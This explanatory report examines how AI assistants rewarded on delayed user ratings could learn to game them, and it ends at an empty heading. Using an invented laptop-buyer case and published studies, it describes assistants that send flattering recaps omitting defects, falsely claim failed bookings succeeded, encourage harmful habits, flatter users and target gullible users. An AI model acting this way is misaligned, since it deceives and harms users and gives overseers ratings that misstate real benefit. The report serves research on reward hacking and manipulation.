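# How AI agents rewarded on delayed user ratings could shape what users remember and report

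## What is a delayed user rating, and how can it part from real benefit?

A delayed rating is a score that a user gives an AI assistant for an interaction after at least some of the consequences have appeared. Users give an immediate rating before anyone knows the consequences. Companies collect ratings partly to learn whether people like the assistant and partly to train it. The timing matters most in training, because training changes the assistant in whatever direction raises the score.

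A well-known weakness of immediate ratings is that users cannot yet tell whether the advice they received is good, so an assistant can earn a high score by confidently promising what they want to hear. Some researchers therefore propose asking for ratings later. But people's memories and judgments of an event can change over time, and an assistant that stays in touch with the user in the meantime might influence both. How much it could influence them depends on how training works and how human memory works, and the evidence on each comes largely from separate fields.

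### How ratings train an assistant

Chat assistants run on language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Developers then adjust the model's behaviour, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people will like a response. Finally, the language model writes many responses, the reward model gives each one a score, called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. This training changes the model's *policy*, the rule that gives each possible action (here, each possible response)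 its probability in a given situation.

Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat with a target of 70°F. It receives a reward of 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Through trial and error, it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold. If the heater stood right beside the thermometer, short bursts of heat would earn the full reward while the far side of the room stayed cold, because the reward depends on the thermometer reading. Human feedback can likewise differ from what it is meant to measure. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point to limit over-optimization of the proxy.

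Companies combine several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things its developers consider. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that human feedback remains central to this stage of training and that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences.

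In the standard setup Lambert describes, an episode consists of one prompt and one response and excludes anything the user does afterwards. A delayed rating extends the episode, because the user makes a decision, lives with the result and perhaps talks to the assistant again before giving a score. An outcome-rewarded agent is an AI system trained to raise such a score, where "agent" means a system that acts over a series of steps. Intervening contact, which is possible only when the rating is delayed, is any exchange between agent and user after the outcome begins to show and before the user gives the rating.

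Immediate and delayed ratings can differ a good deal even without a long wait. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to shop with a chatbot's help and rate it twice, once after deciding whether to buy and once after the buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. For a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 on a five-point scale. Participants learned the outcome within the same session, so the drop shows the effect of new information, but the study didn't test how the rating would change after a month of living with the product. As a remedy, the researchers propose hindsight simulation, which shows an evaluator a simulated consequence before asking for a rating.

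### The laptop case

In an invented example, Ruth, a translator who often works on trains, asks an assistant which laptop to buy and says that the battery must last through a working day. The assistant recommends a light model with an excellent screen and assures her that the battery will last. Ruth had been about to buy a cheaper laptop with a duller screen and a bigger battery, but she buys the light one instead. If she had rated the assistant that evening, she would have given it five out of five.

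Over the next month she works on the laptop for twenty days. The screen is as good as the assistant promised, but on six of those days the battery dies by mid-afternoon. She goes back to the assistant twice for help with settings. On the thirtieth day she gets a request to rate, from one to five, how helpful the assistant was in choosing her laptop.

The benefit is how much better off Ruth is because of the assistant, whatever she later says about it. Measuring it would mean comparing her month with the one she would have had with the cheaper machine. Gaming means raising the rating in a way that does not raise the benefit. The assistant's advice affects the final score through a chain of steps: Ruth's decision, the outcome, her experience of it, her memory of it, her judgment, and the number she enters. At each step, the score can change while the benefit stays the same.

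The advice itself can affect the later rating. Suppose the assistant had told Ruth, falsely, that no light laptop lasts a full day, and she had bought the same machine anyway. Her month would have gone the same way, but with lower expectations she might have been less disappointed and rated the advice higher. The way the assistant presents the choice can also matter. If it lays out several options and nudges her towards the light model, she may feel that the choice was entirely her own and blame herself for the battery.

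Some changes in the outcome have nothing to do with the assistant. If a software update made both laptops start faster, Ruth would be happier with hers and her score might rise, even though the assistant had made no more difference to her life than before. She also never notices some parts of the outcome. She does not see how the cheaper laptop would have performed, so its longer battery life cannot lower the score unless somebody tells her about it.

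### Experience and recollection

The next two links depend on a distinction from psychology and economics between experienced and remembered utility. Economists use "utility" for the value of an outcome to a person, which they usually infer from choices. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) calls this "decision utility" and contrasts it with "experienced utility", the pleasure or pain that an outcome brings. The paper uses the second term broadly, for reports made in the moment ("instant utility") and reports made afterwards. In this report, "experienced utility" means only how good or bad an experience is, moment by moment, while it lasts. "Remembered utility" means how good or bad the same experience seems when the person looks back on it.

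Kahneman and his co-authors first give the example of a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and has no preference between the two. If asked to rate them then, he would presumably give both the same score, even though one had hurt him. Kahneman and his co-authors argue that people with normal memory also show smaller gaps between an experience and their later judgment of it.

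Kahneman and colleagues derive the "total utility" of an extended episode by adding up its moments, giving each the same weight. To apply this to Ruth's month with made-up numbers, let each of her fourteen good days count +2 and each of the six bad ones −3. The month totals +10, or half a point a day. Suppose the cheaper laptop would have given her a steady +1 a day, for a total of +20. Her month was pleasant on balance, but the assistant left her ten points worse off, and she could not learn this even from a perfect memory of the month because she never used the other laptop. Now suppose that on the thirtieth day she recalls only two of the six bad days. The sixteen days she remembers average nearly +1.4, which is almost three times the true average and higher than the cheaper laptop's. Nobody calculates a rating this way, and the same article reports that people's retrospective evaluations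 do not add up moments like this. The example only shows how far a score could drift if nothing but recollection changed.

Benefit also includes more than experience. Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis to cases where a separate value judgment has already made experienced utility a relevant criterion. Ruth cares about the money she spent and the deadlines she met, and neither is just a matter of how pleasant her afternoons were.

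People's memories of an event can change because they reconstruct it when they recall it. *The cognitive neuroscience of constructive memory* (Schacter and Addis, 2007) describes a widely held view that episodic memory, the memory of particular past events, is constructive and prone to errors. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, which compares human and animal memory, describes people as storing the features of an event separately and recombining them at recall. *Distinct mechanisms and functions of episodic memory* presents a framework in which people can also use general knowledge to fill in details they never paid attention to. Ruth probably did not note what time her battery ran out each day. When the rating request arrives, she pieces together the month from what she noticed, what she believes about the laptop and, quite possibly, what the assistant told her about it last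 week.

Feelings pose a similar difficulty. Robinson and Barrett (2009) discuss a review of several literatures in which people's general beliefs about emotion seemed to influence their reports of past feelings more than their reports in the moment. If Ruth thinks of herself as someone who loves well-made things, that belief may account for some of the pleasure she reports.

*Why might animals remember?* cautions that reconstructed memories aren't necessarily unreliable, and that memory can still be a good guide in ordinary circumstances even though laboratory procedures can reliably induce errors. Ruth may well remember her dead batteries accurately. What matters for training is whether an agent could shift recollection often enough, across many users, to raise its average score.

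### Three ways a report can mislead

A user who remembers accurately what happened must still judge it and then report that judgment. A score can therefore mislead because the user misremembers what happened, judges an accurate memory poorly, or gives a rating that doesn't match their judgment.

In a case of false memory, Ruth recalls two dead batteries when there were six. She sensibly weighs what she recalls and reports her verdict honestly. A note from each of those afternoons would expose the error.

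Such a note would not help if Ruth remembered all six but misjudged them. She might wrongly believe that every light laptop fails this often, and so judge hers by the wrong standard. Or she might leave an important fact out of her judgment. Kahneman and colleagues report that people ignore the duration of a pleasant or unpleasant episode in their overall evaluation of it "even when it is accurately known", although the same people agree that duration matters once someone draws their attention to it.

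Data from real users provide weak evidence of the mistaken standard. Sharma and colleagues studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with the assistant Claude. The share of thumbs-up was above the average for all rated conversations when the transcript showed signs that the assistant had led a user to a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's output, or adopted its value judgments, in ways at odds with their own values, and users often expressed regret in those conversations. A plausible reading is that people rate an assistant lower for harm they can see, but still approve of it when the harm is a false belief, because they think the belief is true. However, automated classifiers sorted the conversations, and the data are observational, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

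Finally, Ruth may remember well, judge that the advice deserved a two, and still enter a four. She may want to be polite to an assistant that has been friendly, or hope that a high score will end the messages. She may also answer a different question from the one the company meant, and score the help with settings that she got last week. Wording alone can cause this. In an experiment with short film clips that Kahneman and colleagues describe, researchers asked viewers how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall, then worried that viewers might take this to mean the most extreme moment. In a follow-up study, viewers instead ranked the clips for a future audience, and the results were very similar. Misreading therefore probably didn't explain the original finding, but the researchers had to run another study to find out. A company that sees only a number between one and five has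 no such check, so it can't tell which of these reasons led to Ruth's four.

### Gaming without intention

This can happen without the assistant planning to deceive anyone. As OpenAI describes the training process, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. No step checks why a response scored well, so the assistant could learn to raise its ratings without any notion of what a rating is.

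Suppose the assistant sends thousands of buyers like Ruth a short message in the fourth week, and the wording varies by chance. Some messages ask how they are enjoying the screen, and others ask how the battery is holding up. Many things that affect individual scores, such as a good month at work or a bad night's sleep, are unrelated to the wording and tend to average out over so many people. If the messages about the screen lead to slightly higher scores, that difference does not average out, and training will make such messages more common. This can happen even if no developer intends it and the system has no concept of memory. The example assumes that a single question about the screen can change people's scores, which would need to be tested in experiments on people.

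A similar problem has already occurred with immediate ratings. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later wrote that it had not intended this behaviour, and that user feedback had probably amplified it by favouring agreeable responses. A small group of users had tried the new model before its release and seemed to like it. In another statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. Its early assessment attributes the problem to several changes made at once, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

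## What does waiting for the outcome improve?

A user who waits for the outcome can rate what happened instead of what the assistant promised. On the evening Ruth bought her laptop, her five out of five would have been mostly a prediction about the battery, based largely on what the assistant had told her. A month later, she can judge the battery from her own use.

Waiting for the outcome changes which answers earn a high score. A false assurance about the battery may gain the assistant a point that evening, but a month later it has led to a bad purchase, and Ruth will probably rate the assistant lower for it. Honest advice would have excited her less that evening, but it does better in the later comparison. Some harms also appear only after people act. Some of the users Sharma and colleagues observed regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, and a rating collected before they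 sent them could not have reflected that regret.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues turn this argument into a training method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. In their model, the user first talks to the AI system and then acts on the conversation while the world responds. The user's utility is the total reward over this second phase. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less:

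U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An immediate rating comes before any of these rewards, so it can only reflect what the user expects. Liang and colleagues call this expectation the foresight value and contrast it with a hindsight value. For a finite number of possible situations, the two are:

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) × EU(s, z)

Here s is a possible state of the world after the conversation, such as one in which the light laptop's battery lasts all day, and Σ sums over all such states. The user's state of mind is z, and EU(s, z) is the user's expected utility if the world is in state s and the user acts on z. The two values differ only in their probabilities. The foresight value uses b(s | z), the probability the user gives each state after talking to the assistant. The hindsight value uses P(s | w), which comes from a world model, a program that predicts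 what would happen from its own information w.

Suppose the light laptop is worth +1 to Ruth if the battery lasts and −1 if it does not, and the assistant's assurance leads her to think there is a 90% chance that it will last. Her foresight value is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a world model with access to independent battery tests puts the chance at 30%, the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A bolder assurance might raise Ruth's estimate to 99% and the foresight value to 0.98. The hindsight value would stay at −0.4 because she would still be buying the same laptop, so the assistant can raise it only by changing what she buys.

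This works only if the simulated outcome does not depend on what the assistant said. If the world model's input included the conversation, it might treat the claim about the battery as true and simulate a month of full working days, so the evaluator would see a good outcome and the false claim would raise the reward. Liang and colleagues therefore propose leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The prompt must still include the user's decision, in this case which laptop Ruth bought. They argue that even an inaccurate world model would work, because its errors do not depend on the assistant's words, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to distort them. That removes a reason to mislead the user, although an assistant could still learn to recommend products for which the world model predicts overly favorable outcomes.

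### How long is long enough?

Some consequences always arrive after the rating, however late the company asks for it. Liang and colleagues prove a result about how much this matters. They consider an evaluator who sees what happened for N steps after each of two interactions and picks the one that went better. They assume that this evaluator is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that the probability of picking the first is

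σ(β(R₁ − R₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

R₁ and R₂ are the total discounted rewards of the two interactions, and β sets how reliably the evaluator picks the one with the larger total. If the totals are equal, the evaluator is equally likely to pick either. The further apart they are, the more often the evaluator picks the better interaction.

The rewards that the evaluator has not yet seen start at step N + 1, where the discount is already γᴺ⁺¹. Adding up all the later discounts gives γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ). The unseen part can therefore change the comparison by at most

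ε = γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − γ),

and the evaluator's probability of picking the first interaction lies between σ(β(R₁ − R₂ − ε)) and σ(β(R₁ − R₂ + ε)). As N grows, ε shrinks towards zero, and the evaluator's choices approach those of someone who had seen every consequence. Ordinary immediate feedback is the case N = 0.

How fast ε shrinks depends heavily on γ. ε is γᴺ⁺¹ times the largest possible difference between two interactions. If a step is one day and γ is 0.9, ε is about 4% of that maximum after a thirty-day wait. If γ is 0.99, so that a day next month counts for about three quarters as much as a day now, ε is still 73% of the maximum after the same wait. These are worst cases, but they suggest that a month may be long enough to judge a laptop and far too short to judge career advice.

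The assumption about the evaluator matters more for delayed ratings. A Boltzmann-rational evaluator makes mistakes, but they don't systematically favor either option. Suppose instead that something adds an error e to the evaluator's comparison, so that the probability becomes σ(β(R₁ − R₂ + e)). A longer wait shrinks ε but does not by itself change e. If an agent could increase e by talking to the user during the wait, training could reward it for doing so, and a longer wait would give it more opportunities.

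No such conversation takes place in Liang and colleagues' model, because the AI system stops communicating with the user once the user starts to act. They reason that people's assessments of outcomes they have already experienced should be "significantly less uncertain (and thus less influenceable)" than their forecasts. That is plausible for a single fact, such as whether the battery died this afternoon, but less obvious for a whole month that someone sums up from memory, a case the proof does not cover.

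### Training on simulated outcomes

To test the method, Liang and colleagues built an artificial shop with ten kinds of product. In each scenario, a customer who needed one particular feature chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot could see the full product table. The customers were simulated by Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model from Meta, which made their purchases, predicted the outcomes and judged which of two conversations had been more satisfactory. The chatbots being trained were two smaller Llama models. In one version of the training, the larger model judged the conversations straight after they ended, and in the other it was first shown a simulated outcome.

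The researchers scored true utility as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature. For any other purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C had it and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B cost $1,010, but its listing did not specify the resolution. Buying C would score 1, and buying A would score 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B was an 8K set, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

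With Llama-2-7b, training on immediate feedback produced an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71, meaning customers would have been better off buying nothing. Training with partial hindsight, in which the evaluator sees only some of the outcome information, lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18, so customers were slightly better off than if they had bought nothing.

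These figures come from training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps generating and scoring new responses. A second algorithm, which learned from a fixed set of comparisons, did less damage with immediate feedback; its utility was −0.51. This fits the general worry about proxies, since the method that optimized the score more actively also moved further from what the customers needed. Liang and colleagues also repeated the PPO training using the chatbot's own, weaker world model. Utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, which supports their claim that even a fairly inaccurate simulation can help.

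Simulations of restaurant and course recommendations gave similar results. The chatbots trained with hindsight on the shop task also did better on general tests of truthfulness. On one group of hallucination tests, which measure how well a model avoids or recognises invented facts, average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

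### The shopping study with people

In the shopping study where ratings fell once buyers learned the outcome, Liang and colleagues also tested a chatbot trained with hindsight. Each of the 200 participants faced one shopping scenario. Half used this chatbot, and half used the one trained on immediate feedback. After the second rating, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

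| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at the first ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots and might have chosen the worse one. The difference was clear in the second ratings. The difference in true utility is the best evidence for the method, because the researchers calculated it from the purchases and the product table, without using satisfaction ratings.

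The study provides much less evidence about waiting itself. Half the participants finished everything in under five minutes, so the study did not test memory. The chatbot had no contact with participants between the outcome and the second rating. Participants who bought nothing received no new information. An abstract for a workshop version credits the improvement to "the hindsight gained by simply delaying human feedback", but the delay in the shopping study was only a few minutes.

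The setting also made the outcome unusually easy to judge. The researchers had told each participant which feature mattered, and it is simple to check whether a television has 8K resolution. Ruth's judgment is harder because she has to weigh a good screen against six bad afternoons, and she may no longer be sure how many there were.

### Two days later, in everyday use

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small field study, covers a longer gap. It tested BITE, a browser extension that prompts people to rate their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini twice. The first prompt appears when a conversation falls into one of nine topics, such as shopping, travel or homework. The extension then checks the user's Gmail for a message on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation. For example, a booking confirmation might match a chat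 about a trip. When the extension finds a match, it prompts the user for the second rating.

Eight participants used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. The answers ran from 1 to 5, and the changes were mostly unfavourable to the assistants:

| Question | Ratings raised | Ratings lowered | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
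| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below .05. Only the p-value for trust is below .05, and a standard correction for testing five questions at once would raise it above that threshold. The p-value for clarity is surprisingly high given 29 falls and no rises, probably because the test compared averages for each participant, which leaves at most eight data points. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call the findings exploratory, and that seems right. The table also omits one question that participants answered, whether the response was helpful, which is the closest to what a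 company would normally ask.

The interviews are more informative about why people changed their minds. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when telling colleagues about a workplace policy. A colleague replied that the policy had been repealed, and the participant confirmed this from another source and lowered the rating. Another participant discussed a school project with an assistant, then read several research papers and raised the scores for relevance and accuracy. Both had learned something that helped them judge the answer's quality, as the argument for delay predicts.

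Still, BITE made remembering easier than an ordinary rating request would. The follow-up screen showed the original question and answer and a summary of what the user had done since. Participants could reread the advice before judging it, whereas Ruth gets only a request for a number. The results therefore provide little evidence of how people rate advice they have to recall unaided.

It is also unclear how many of the second ratings followed a real consequence. Homework made up 69% of the captured conversations, and a matching email does not prove that the user acted on the advice. Some of the 71 pairs may compare only a first look with a second look. Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected no objective outcomes, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell better judgment from changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it is known. Being asked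 repeatedly may also have influenced participants. One said that the surveys made them notice how affirming the assistant tended to be and become more critical.

### Other attempts to use later feedback

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on hindsight, but without a real delay. Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected ratings after a real delay and did no training. Other recent work also covers parts of the problem.

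*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train a model on the user's next message. If a user complains, "I said YES or NO only", the method gives the model this complaint together with the original request and checks which words of its first answer become less likely. Those words probably contributed to the problem. The paper also refers to this as hindsight, but it extends only to the next turn of the conversation. A follow-up message can show that an answer ignored an instruction, but rarely exposes problems that take longer to appear, such as a laptop battery that dies in the third week.

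*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) considers longer delays, in agents that make business decisions. A customer who receives a poor delivery may order less several weeks later, and the agent has to connect the two events. The agent is judged on business outcomes instead of user ratings, so the results don't depend on what users remember. But the records of these outcomes have gaps. When a shop runs out of stock, the sales log doesn't include customers who leave without buying, so an agent's bad decision can also keep some of the lost sales out of the record.

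Two studies of personal conversations asked people about the effects later, but neither used the answers for training. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), 61.7% of the people who had talked to a chatbot about a breakup reported a sudden insight during the session, compared with 19.3% of a control group. Among those who responded seven days later, the figures were 55.7% and 22.8%. A favourable first report can evidently last a week, although feeling a sudden insight is not the same as benefiting from the conversation.

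A much larger trial did compare later reports with a measure of benefit. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for twenty minutes, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships or, in the control group, about their hobbies. Immediately afterwards, the people who had discussed a problem reported slightly lower well-being than the control group, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later. An immediate judgment would have counted against the advice, so waiting can also correct an impression that was too negative.

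At the follow-up, about three quarters of the people who had received personal advice said they had followed it. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. In the hobby group, people who had followed some suggestion from the chatbot also answered about one point higher than those who had not. The advice and hobby groups did not differ in well-being, although the advice group's ratings on their own would have made the advice look useful. Luettgau and colleagues caution that people who follow advice may differ from those who do not, for example because they were already more motivated to change something. The participants had lived with the advice for weeks and may have reported their experience sincerely, but they could not know how they would have felt after a chat about hobbies.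 The researchers could estimate that only because they had a control group.

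## When would training favour changing the recollection over improving the outcome?

If an outcome-rewarded agent can either improve a user's outcome or improve how the user remembers it, training will tend to favour whichever adds more to the rating. An invented formula shows how the two compare:

rating = 1 + 3b + m

Here b is the benefit, from 0 to 1, and m is how much the user's recollection of the outcome shifts the rating. If the recollection is accurate, m is 0 and the rating runs from 1 for no benefit to 4 for the largest possible benefit. If the user remembers the outcome as better than it was, m is positive.

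Suppose another buyer, Omar, has had a benefit b of 0.5 from his new laptop, which is more than Ruth got from hers. Some time before he gets the rating request, the assistant can send him one message. The message could explain a power setting that makes the battery last longer, which would raise b to 0.6. Or it could be a cheerful recap of his month that dwells on the screen and leaves out the battery.

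| What the assistant sends | b | m | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Battery advice | 0.6 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Recap with a strong effect on recollection | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Recap with a weak effect on recollection | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.6 |

If the assistant can send only one of these messages, training pushes it towards the recap when m is 0.4 and towards the battery advice when m is 0.1. The two have the same effect on the rating when m is 0.3, which is three times the gain in benefit. Experiments on memory and judgment could show how large m can get in real people.

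Training would favour the recap more when there is little left to improve. If the best available battery setting raised b by only 0.02, it would add 0.06 to the rating, and even the weak recap would add more. Omar has already bought the laptop by the time of any intervening contact, so the assistant may have few ways left to make it serve him better.

A recap can also leave the user worse off. Suppose Omar was about to return the laptop for a better one, and the recap persuades him to keep it. If b falls to 0.4 and m is 0.4, he gives a rating of 2.6 instead of the 2.5 he would have given without the recap. But some users may notice what the recap leaves out and resent it. If one user in five lowers the rating by one point, and the rest still raise it by 0.4, the average gain drops to 0.12 and the battery advice again produces the larger gain.

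### Who does the scoring

Part of the problem is that users give a delayed rating after further contact with the agent, which can change how they judge what happened earlier. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this mathematically. In its model, a person's evaluation of an AI system's actions depends on their "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the evaluation. The system's actions can change that state. One of the objectives the paper compares, called final reward, scores everything that happened according to the person's state at the end.

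In their example, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob would score the first exposure at −100 but, once converted, would score each later one at +100. If he scores each exposure as it happens, the total only becomes positive at the third. Under final reward, one exposure is enough to make the total positive, because Bob is already converted when he scores it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that final reward gives even more of a "carte blanche" for influence than scoring each moment as it happens.

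A delayed rating has much the same structure if recollection counts as part of the cognitive state. But this argument is about which behaviour would earn the most reward, and a real training run may never produce it.

### What training needs to find the recap

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish three claims about an incentive. It is *present* if a behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* if the learning system would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the system performs the behaviour. In Omar's case, the formula shows only that the incentive is present. For training to produce an agent that sends flattering recaps, at least four more conditions must hold.

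The agent needs some way to affect the recollection. The obvious way is to contact the user between the purchase and the rating, but the agent could also start at the time of purchase. When Omar buys the laptop, the agent might tell him that the screen is what he will remember in a month. A company that bans messages between purchase and rating would stop the recap but not this remark. Hindsight simulation avoids much of the problem because the evaluator is not recalling a month of use.

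The effect must also be large enough to stand out from other influences on the rating. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point. If n users get the recap and n do not, the difference between the two average ratings has a standard error of √(2/n). With 50 users in each group, a shift of 0.4 points is twice the standard error. A shift of 0.1 needs 800 users in each group to reach the same ratio. Reinforcement learning faces the same noise, although it does not run this test. Delayed ratings may also be scarce, since users have more time to lose interest. In the BITE field study, well under half of the conversations received both ratings. A small company might therefore never collect enough ratings for a recap with a small effect to influence training, though a company with millions of users could.

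The third condition is exploration. Training can only reinforce messages that the agent sometimes sends. If it never writes a recap that leaves out the battery, it cannot learn that such recaps earn higher ratings. This condition seems easy to meet, because assistants routinely write summaries and friendly check-ins, and any summary leaves something out.

Finally, training must credit the recap with the rating that comes later. It may not if each message counts as a separate episode with its own immediate score. *MONA* (2025) proposes deliberately preventing this by not crediting an action with rewards that arrive at later steps. Instead, an overseer estimates how useful each action will be for the future, and the agent receives this approval as part of its immediate reward. A recap sent in the third week would then earn nothing from the rating on the thirtieth day, though it could still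 earn reward from the overseer's approval. The aim is to replace reward hacking over several steps with single-step reward hacking, which is easier to address. If the company let the agent put its recap in the same message as the rating request, the recap and the rating would fall within one step, and the method would probably not remove the incentive.

Companies can also restore the link without noticing. Krueger and colleagues gave a simple learning program two random numbers to predict, both with an average of zero, so the most accurate prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable afterwards, and so easier to predict. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not learn this trick. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several copies of the program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies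 of the best fifth. The programs then often learned the trick, although the measure of performance had not changed.

A company could do something similar by training each message on its immediate effects and then releasing whichever version of the assistant got the best delayed ratings. Choosing between versions this way would reward the recap even though no single training step would.

The period over which training counts rewards also matters. Carroll and colleagues point out that a longer period gives a system more ways to influence people and more time for that influence to raise its rewards. It also leaves time for the influence to reduce them. Clickbait may win clicks today but lose the user's trust later, so training that counts later clicks can discourage it. A flattering recap could likewise lose Omar's trust if he keeps using the assistant and his battery keeps dying. But if the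 rating on the thirtieth day is the last reward counted, any trust lost after that doesn't affect training.

### An experiment with simulated users

The closest experiment is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024), which used small models and simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO learns from single responses marked as good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In each round, the assistant held a batch of new conversations with another language model, which played the user and rated the assistant's messages from 1 to 10. The researchers marked the top sixteenth of the conversations as good and the bottom sixteenth as bad, updated the assistant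 and began again.

They did this in four environments:

| Environment | Situation | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user describes a problem such as drinking or gambling | Encourage the behaviour |
| Booking-assistance | A booking fails, but the user cannot see the error | Claim that it succeeded, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action-advice | A user wonders whether to try something risky for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks |
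| Political-questions | A user asks about a political topic | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had shown almost none of it outside action-advice. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behaviour.

Action-advice comes closest to a delayed rating. In one conversation, a user stressed by work asks whether online bingo is a safe way to relax. After the assistant answers, a language model estimates the probability that the user will play, and the simulation uses that probability to decide at random whether they do. Users who take the harmful action have a good experience, which can raise their ratings of the assistant's later messages. KTO then treats every message in a highly rated conversation as a good example, so it also reinforces the opening advice based on how the user felt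 afterwards. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to take the harmful action.

The experiment shows that training can credit early advice for later feedback, at least over two turns. But the assistant raised its ratings by changing what users did, and nothing in the simulation corresponds to m. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to improve ratings as they did here. When they tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase much compared with one or two turns. This method might have even more trouble learning from a month of occasional messages, though better algorithms could change that.

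### Gaming only the users it works on

In another therapy-talk test, the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning harmful responses could win their approval. The assistant received background notes describing these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when gameable users made up just 2% of the total, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

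The assistant learned to identify gameable users even when the notes did not mention gullibility and the only difference was that these users liked red and the others liked blue. When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, it had to tell them apart during the conversation. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

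This complicates the earlier calculation, which gave everyone the same m. Suppose a recap raises ratings by one point among 2% of users and lowers them by 0.05 among the rest, who find it mildly annoying. Sending it to all users would lower the average rating by about 0.03, but sending it only to the 2% would raise the average by 0.02. An experiment on people that found an average effect near zero would therefore not rule out gaming by an agent that could tell users apart.

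Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies, and both partly backfired. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, but the assistant scored better on safety tests, so it looked safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in booking-assistance the assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and started steering users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. A filter against false statements might similarly push Omar's assistant towards omission, because it would catch a claim that the battery had never died but probably not a recap that left the battery out.

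### Which models learn to exploit users

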